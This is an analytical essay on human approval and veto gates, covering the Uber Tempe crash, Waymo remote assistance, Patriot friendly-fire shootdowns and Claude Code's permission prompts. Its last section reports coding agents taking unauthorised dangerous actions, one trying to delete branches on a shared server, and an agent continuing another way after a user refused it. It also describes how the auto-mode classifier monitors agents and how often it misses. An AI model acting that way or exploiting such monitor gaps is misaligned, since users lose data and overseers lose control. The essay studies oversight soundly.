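On a Sunday evening in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to watch the road and intervene in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

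| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
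| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but took 4.4 seconds to identify the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

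Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take control if necessary. After that, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding set limits on deceleration and on how quickly braking built up. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

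When the suppression began, avoiding the pedestrian already required harder braking than the second rule allowed, so removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. With both rules in place, only the operator could stop the car quickly, and the software used five-sixths of the remaining time before alerting her.

Without either rule, the car could at least have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. A simple calculation from the recorded speeds suggests an impact at roughly 23 mph instead of 39 if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same maximum deceleration and the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

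An earlier alert probably wouldn't have prevented the crash either. About 19 minutes before it, the operator had taken control three seconds after the car warned her that its automation was disengaging. That is close to the average in the takeover experiments, but more than twice the 1.2 seconds an earlier alert would have given her.

An operator who had been watching the road would have had much more time. When the car first detected the pedestrian, she was about 107 metres away and in clear view. Full braking from 44 mph takes roughly 22 metres on that road, which leaves about four seconds to notice her and react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's design could work only if the operator always noticed danger before the software did.

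The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its failure to address *automation complacency* among the contributing causes. Automation complacency resembles approval fatigue, but the person stops watching for rare failures, whereas in approval fatigue they stop reading requests. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had gone from two people per car to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars unless someone had reported a problem.

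The car also had a faster safeguard, automatic emergency braking installed by its manufacturer, Volvo. This system shut down whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

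After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on, removed the suppression and let its own software brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber had justified waiting for a human by the risk of false alarms, but that problem may have had a technical solution all along.

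### Ten seconds and then a stop

Uber's operator had to be ready at every moment, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021 and is applied by the EU and Japan, specifies what must happen after that request. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, at first up to 60 km/h and, since a later amendment, up to 130 km/h.

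When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a take-over request. It keeps driving while the driver responds, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, switching on the hazard lights and slowing the car to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the car has a severe fault. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², firm but well short of an emergency stop.

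Ten seconds is nearly four times the average take-over time in the experiments and matches the period Walch and colleagues considered adequate. At 130 km/h, however, the car travels 361 metres in that time and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The system can request a takeover early enough for a planned change such as a motorway exit, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake or swerve without the driver's approval when a collision is imminent.

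A level 3 car stops if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. In Tempe, the car kept driving towards the pedestrian while the software waited for a person to act. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, but the regulation doesn't assume that the driver will respond in time.

Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the system may give her control only when it also confirms that she is attentive, for instance by checking that she is looking mainly at the road. She can also override the system by steering or braking firmly enough. The gaze check is a better test of attention than a sensor in the steering wheel, but the drivers in Volvo's experiment who looked straight at the obstacle would have passed it.

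### Questions from a driverless car

A robotaxi often has no driver, so its operating company employs *remote assistants*, who see what the car's sensors record and answer the queries it sends. The public knew little about their work until February 2026, when US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies a letter with 14 questions, including how often people intervene and how long they take. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

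The companies use remote workers differently. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists only give advice and that a truck should remain safe if none of them responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. It gave no response times. May Mobility's workers can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is close to approval in the strict sense. Tesla lets remote operators control a vehicle directly, but only starting from a standstill and at limited speed.

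Waymo, which then had more than 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 paid trips a week, described its arrangement in the most detail. The car requests help in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. A remote assistant might check whether a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. She doesn't watch any particular car between requests, and can't steer, accelerate or brake. The car can reject her suggestion or delay acting on it, for instance because a cyclist has come into view.

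The one exception is that a specially trained worker in the US could prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used this function outside training.

When a car asks a remote assistant for help, it usually resolves the ambiguity before she replies and can proceed without her. The request is an approval gate only if the car can't resolve the ambiguity and stays where it is until she replies. An observer can't tell the two kinds of request apart unless she is slow to reply.

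Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, so sending a request and returning an answer takes roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This transmission time, which Waymo compares to the blink of an eye, excludes the time the assistant takes to respond. The senator had asked for the average and worst-case time until a person begins to respond. Waymo's letter to him put the average time from request to answer, including the assistant's review, at "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case. Since transmission typically takes half a second or less, the assistant's review and any wait for an assistant account for most of the delay.

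Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Averaged over a week's trips, that is less than two minutes of working time per trip, including breaks and time spent on collisions. The cars must therefore request help rarely or get quick answers. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

Waymo withheld the share of sessions in which a person's input changes the car's plan, calling it a trade secret. This is the number most relevant to whether the confirmations are worthwhile, and without it nobody outside the company can estimate how many mistakes the assistants prevent. The assistants can also make mistakes. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office points to an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on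 this. The office also found that the companies set their own limits for acceptable network latency.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some stayed there long enough to hold up the vehicles behind them. The company suspended its service that evening.

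Waymo explained the cause a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can cross without help. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a burst of requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

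A single fault had made a large part of the fleet request the same confirmation at once, which the simple queue formula doesn't allow for. As an invented example, suppose 70 assistants take 20 seconds per answer, so together they can handle 12,600 requests an hour. If 1,000 cars each need confirmation after every two minutes of driving, they could send up to 30,000 an hour. Even with every assistant working at full speed and a perfect network, the cars would wait nearly three minutes at each junction, longer than they spend driving between junctions, and the streets would fill with stationary cars.

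Stopping when in doubt is sensible for a car in normal traffic, but it is unsafe for everyone else when dozens of cars do it during a blackout, possibly in front of a fire engine. Delay in the blackout largely hurt other people, who had no say in how many assistants Waymo employed, whereas in the earlier calculations it hurt the company whose agent was idle.

Waymo has several centres and can transfer work if one fails. This protects it against losing assistants, but not against a surge in requests, which reaches all the centres at once. To handle a surge, Waymo could keep more people in reserve or take cars off the road before the queue gets too long. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will bring in more workers or make fewer robotaxis available if needed.

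Waymo's announced remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. It said it would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and would adapt its confirmation checks to the size of its fleet. In effect, this replaces case-by-case confirmation with advance approval for a situation the software already handled. The change makes sense if the remote assistants nearly always answered yes and were right to. Waymo has the records to check this, but hasn't published how often they said no.

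## Approval and veto in missile defence

A Waymo car that gets no answer at a dark junction can stay where it is, but soldiers defending a base against missiles can't wait, because the missile will arrive whether or not they have decided. If they fire too readily, though, they may hit one of their own aircraft.

Crews of the US Army's Patriot system have had to balance these risks since the 1980s. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the sky, a computer that classifies them, and launchers that fire interceptor missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of experience with Army air defence to describe how crews used and misused the system.

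### One weapon, two modes

In *semi-automatic* mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In *automatic* mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation, and researchers call them *management by consent* and *management by exception*. In either mode, the operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Short warning times push crews towards the automatic mode, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the radar picks up a ballistic missile 100 km away, approaching at 1.5 km a second. It will land in 67 seconds. If the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, the crew has 37 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, an operator who must authorise each shot has less than four seconds per missile.

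Switching from approval to a veto means the battery fires at tracks the operator hasn't examined, instead of letting them through. She still has the same 37 seconds to find the one track in ten that might be a friendly aircraft. Firing by default is better if nearly all the tracks are missiles, but terrible if many are aircraft.

Patriot's engineers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. Later upgrades let Patriot intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal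 reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 one morning in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot interceptor hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

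The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their display indicated that an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The battery got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

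The missing reply was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. Patriot's computer already used the lack of an IFF response as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile. The other criteria, such as the flight profile, were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have. Asking the transponder again couldn't reveal that the transponder was broken. The crew needed information that didn't depend on it, or more time:

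| Possible check | What it required | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | A working transponder | The Tornado's had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | Current codes in the battery's equipment | Nobody had loaded them |
| A view of the wider airspace | Direct voice and data links to battalion headquarters | The equipment was still on its way from the US, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
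| Waiting for the flight path to change | A crew willing to hold fire | Training had taught crews to react quickly and engage early |

The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, though Mode 1 might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The board also thought that better information about the surrounding airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting to see whether the symbol changed would have meant risking their lives.

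The published accounts don't make clear how much of the launch was automatic. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like consent, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Requiring consent would have made little difference if the crew had only the same symbol and missing reply to judge by.

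### The F-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This was in effect an approval gate, because no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor reached the area, its seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

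The director had opened the gate without realising that he was approving a shot. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand because he hadn't done so. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The other two of the war's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

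Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two errors mean Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, and when real targets are that rare, even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of alarms false. The nine real missiles were all ballistic, so the 18% is a poor measure of how often the anti-radiation warning was right. It also covers only the alarms that led to a shot.

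The Defense Science Board was not very surprised that Mode 4 had worked so badly in the war, because it had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared information poorly, so a battery "can be very much alone". It wanted Patriot to give operators more control and recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. These corridors are a form of advance approval, and they help a crew distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile even if the aircraft's transponder fails.

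### Training people to agree

According to Hawley, Patriot crews had learned to trust the system without question. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills that got people certified quickly, in which success meant following the procedure correctly. The British board likewise found that training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

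An operator who has practised only with correct classifications has learned to confirm them. Her training record may look excellent, because confirming was always the right answer. Instructors would have to include incorrect classifications to test whether she can catch them.

The commanding general at the Army's air defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator must watch for hours while almost nothing happens, then work out within a minute what the computer is doing and whether it is right. Hawley argues that people are very bad at this, and that a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice.

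Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as vindication. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that training had taught crews to trust the system. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, Hawley still thought training was too short and said operators moved on before becoming proficient.

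### What the experiments found

Aviation researchers have tested management by consent and management by exception under calmer conditions. The cleanest comparison is in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002). Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft, under manual control, consent and exception. The computer's advice was always right for one group and wrong 5% of the time for the other, and nobody knew in advance which group they were in.

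Consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, plausibly because it spared operators the manual work but still made them look at each proposal. The effect of the automation level on ratings of workload, awareness and trust was less consistent, and depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice. Twelve participants, only some of whom saw bad advice, are too few to estimate reliably how many errors either arrangement would catch. A task with four aircraft is also very different from defending against a missile salvo, where people can die if nobody has time to approve a proposal.

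Consent did worse in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), by Olson and Sarter, who had earlier found in a survey that airline pilots generally preferred it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents under instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals. In others, the automation proposed to carry out a reasonable instruction inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the automation's proposal.

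They often failed to notice the conflict and let the proposal go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worse at noticing the automation's mistakes than at noticing incompatible goals, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. The tactical director in the F-18 case made much the same error when he gave an order that set off a further action he hadn't foreseen.

Every descent used consent, so the experiment didn't test whether a veto would have worked better. It showed that experienced professionals can approve an action without understanding its consequences. A display that stated those consequences might help. The tactical director's display would have had to show that making a launcher ready would fire a missile.

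### Directive 3000.09

US policy on such weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an *autonomous* weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous system that an operator can override is called *operator-supervised*. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Patriot's category seems to depend on which mode the crew chooses.

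The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Instead, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, points out that the 2023 text still doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. Some of the other requirements are more concrete:

- The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
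- The military must test it under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who is trying to defeat it.
- Operators need training in its limits, and controls that make clear what they must do and what the system will do by itself.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

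Missile defence is exempt from the review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against *time-critical* attacks, which leave very little time to respond, or *saturation* attacks, which overwhelm the defence with numbers. These systems may select only *materiel* targets, which broadly means equipment and not people, and must still meet the other requirements, including testing and training.

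This exemption makes sense for ballistic missiles, because a defence that can't keep up gets people killed. But limiting the targets to equipment protects people only if the computer classifies the targets correctly. The display showed the Tornado, which had people aboard, as a missile.

The directive also requires that supervisors be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time in seconds. When the target is a friendly aircraft, even the first hit is unacceptable, so a strict reading would require that supervisors have enough time to recognise the mistake and stop the first shot.

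The directive apparently did not change in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. That put the deadline at 3 September. In July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending.

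According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the memorandum requires autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That wouldn't settle whether a person must approve each engagement, since a commander can authorise an automatic mode. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Congress had also added a section on notification of waivers to its defence authorisation act for 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

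Another policy document, an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026, may matter more for the balance between approval and veto. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements could both be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice.

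### Is a veto under a minute real control?

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, that operators often lack such control even when they formally make the decision. An operator with less than a minute, no independent information and training that rewards agreement can do little more than approve the computer's choice, but may still take the blame for it, as the tactical director nearly did.

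A 1987 US law on strategic missile defences required an "affirmative human decision". Hawley writes that automated air defence operated for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement for positive human control, and that developers and users considered it met even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The opposing view is that the important human decision comes before the operator is asked to approve a shot. Suppose a commander knows that no friendly aircraft will enter an area between midnight and six, so she turns on the automatic mode for those hours, against ballistic missiles only. She has had time to consult pilots and planners, and she can be held responsible for the decision. An operator who approved each shot in four seconds would add little to that judgement and might let missiles through. The directive's limits on time and area fit this view, as does the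 idea of anticipatory oversight.

More human involvement at the last moment isn't necessarily safer. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed it climbing.

People can judge badly even when they decide in advance. In 2003 they chose criteria that were far too broad, planned return routes without taking account of the Patriot batteries, and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. They had far more than a minute to get these things right. Commanders who rely on earlier decisions need evidence that their assumptions still hold, and a way to suspend automatic fire when a link fails or aircraft change their routes.

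Even a short veto window can be useful. The Tornado might have survived if the crew had held fire a little longer, and a link to headquarters might have given them a reason to do so. But the operator needs information from outside the system, experience of its errors, and permission to doubt it when her own life may be at stake. A rule about keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee these conditions.

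Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It disagrees with the Pentagon partly about whether machines should select people as targets at all, which better training and faster links wouldn't resolve. That moral objection applies less directly to intercepting an incoming missile, so the argument about missile defence is mostly about whether the weapon can tell a missile from an aircraft.

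After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came during the invasion and Patriot didn't fire again, so the Air Force's ability to answer in time was never tested.

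## Permission prompts in Claude Code and their automated replacement

A coding agent that asks permission waits until its user answers, so the user has far more time than a Patriot crew. The difficulty is the number of requests. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, reads a software project, edits its files and runs *shell commands*, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings used to require approval for every file edit and every shell command. Most of the 15 commercial agents in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also ask for approval of individual commands or calls.

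The prompts are often hard to judge because they show a command and not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script takes a second or two to read, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide (a few involved both).

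### How users answer

Users approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they accepted 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That is plausible, but the number alone doesn't show it, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, which is more than people do, even though software doesn't get tired. The 39% suggests that people are willing to push back when they get a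 single request, in ordinary language, before the work starts. It doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans, since a user who rejects a plan may just prefer a different approach.

Many users set Claude Code to skip some or all prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. It is sensible to pre-authorise something narrow, such as a code formatter. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who write rules.) About 62% had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues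 found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still receive. If users had exempted only harmless commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier than average, and users would probably refuse more of them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests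 all looked alike.

About three-quarters of the same people said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never let it see sensitive data. These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, though, and someone who believes she reads carefully may still miss a command that matters.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

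Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the largest set of behavioural data. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

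Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, less generously, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit a rise in interventions of four percentage points from a low base.

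The trend has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Prompts were on by default for new users, so part of the change is people finding the settings. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. So users were mostly steering the agent, and the data don't show how many harmful actions they stopped.

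With prompts off, a command can also finish before the user can read it, so she can usually stop only what comes next. That is fine for an edit she can reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the February data don't really test it because they measure users' behavior rather than any resulting harm.

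### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's alternative to both constant prompts and no prompts is *auto mode*, which it launched in March 2026. Auto mode is an automated reviewer. It sorts actions before anyone or anything judges them:

1. Reading, searching and other actions that can't change anything go ahead, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, because they cover the commands most capable of doing damage.
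2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead. Programmers normally keep a history of such changes and can inspect or reverse them.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a language model with instructions to allow or block. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
4. If that fast filter flags an action, the model looks at the same evidence again, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

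The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. More than 20 default rules define what it should block, such as permanently destroying data, sending private data outside or skipping review on shared systems. The classifier also judges whether the user asked for the action. In one incident at Anthropic, someone told the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Under auto mode's rules, a vague request like that doesn't authorise a permanent deletion.

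After a block, the agent normally keeps working without human input. It gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where there is no user to ask, it shuts down. The throttle in the EU's trading rules similarly returns control to a person.

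Handling refusals this way can make it harder for users to understand what the agent is doing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from another coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting what they had ruled out.

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the reasoned stage reduced this to 0.4%. However, the full system missed more harmful actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had done something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed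 to.

As in missile defence, many alarms are false when harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the March rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. A person who had to review every block would get far fewer requests than before but would still learn to approve them. When blocks go back to the agent instead, a mistaken one usually leads to one retry.

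Anthropic was frank about the 17%, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reads every request. It couldn't yet say how many people read them that carefully.

### The test with 1,053 people

In August Anthropic published an experiment that addressed this question. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

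The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
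| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In the table, people caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Having people check the commands auto mode let through would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If auto mode had instead checked the 910 commands that people approved, it would have stopped 800 of them.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session. The testers' decline is probably due to approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

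However, fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Prompting testers less often would have helped, but on these figures it wouldn't have brought their catch rate close to the automated reviewer's.

When reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions, those actions must be more common for a gate to be worthwhile. If the engineer in the earlier database example caught 13.6% of harmful deletions instead of half, the gate would break even when about one deletion in 1,100 was harmful, rather than about one in 4,200.

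### How far to trust the 13.6%

Because there were more than a thousand testers, the true rate for people and commands like these is very probably between 11% and 16%. The remaining doubts are about how the test was set up and who ran it.

Anthropic published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. It also reports there that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more finished changes to their code. A vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic designed the comparison and reported its result. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted or how it picked them.

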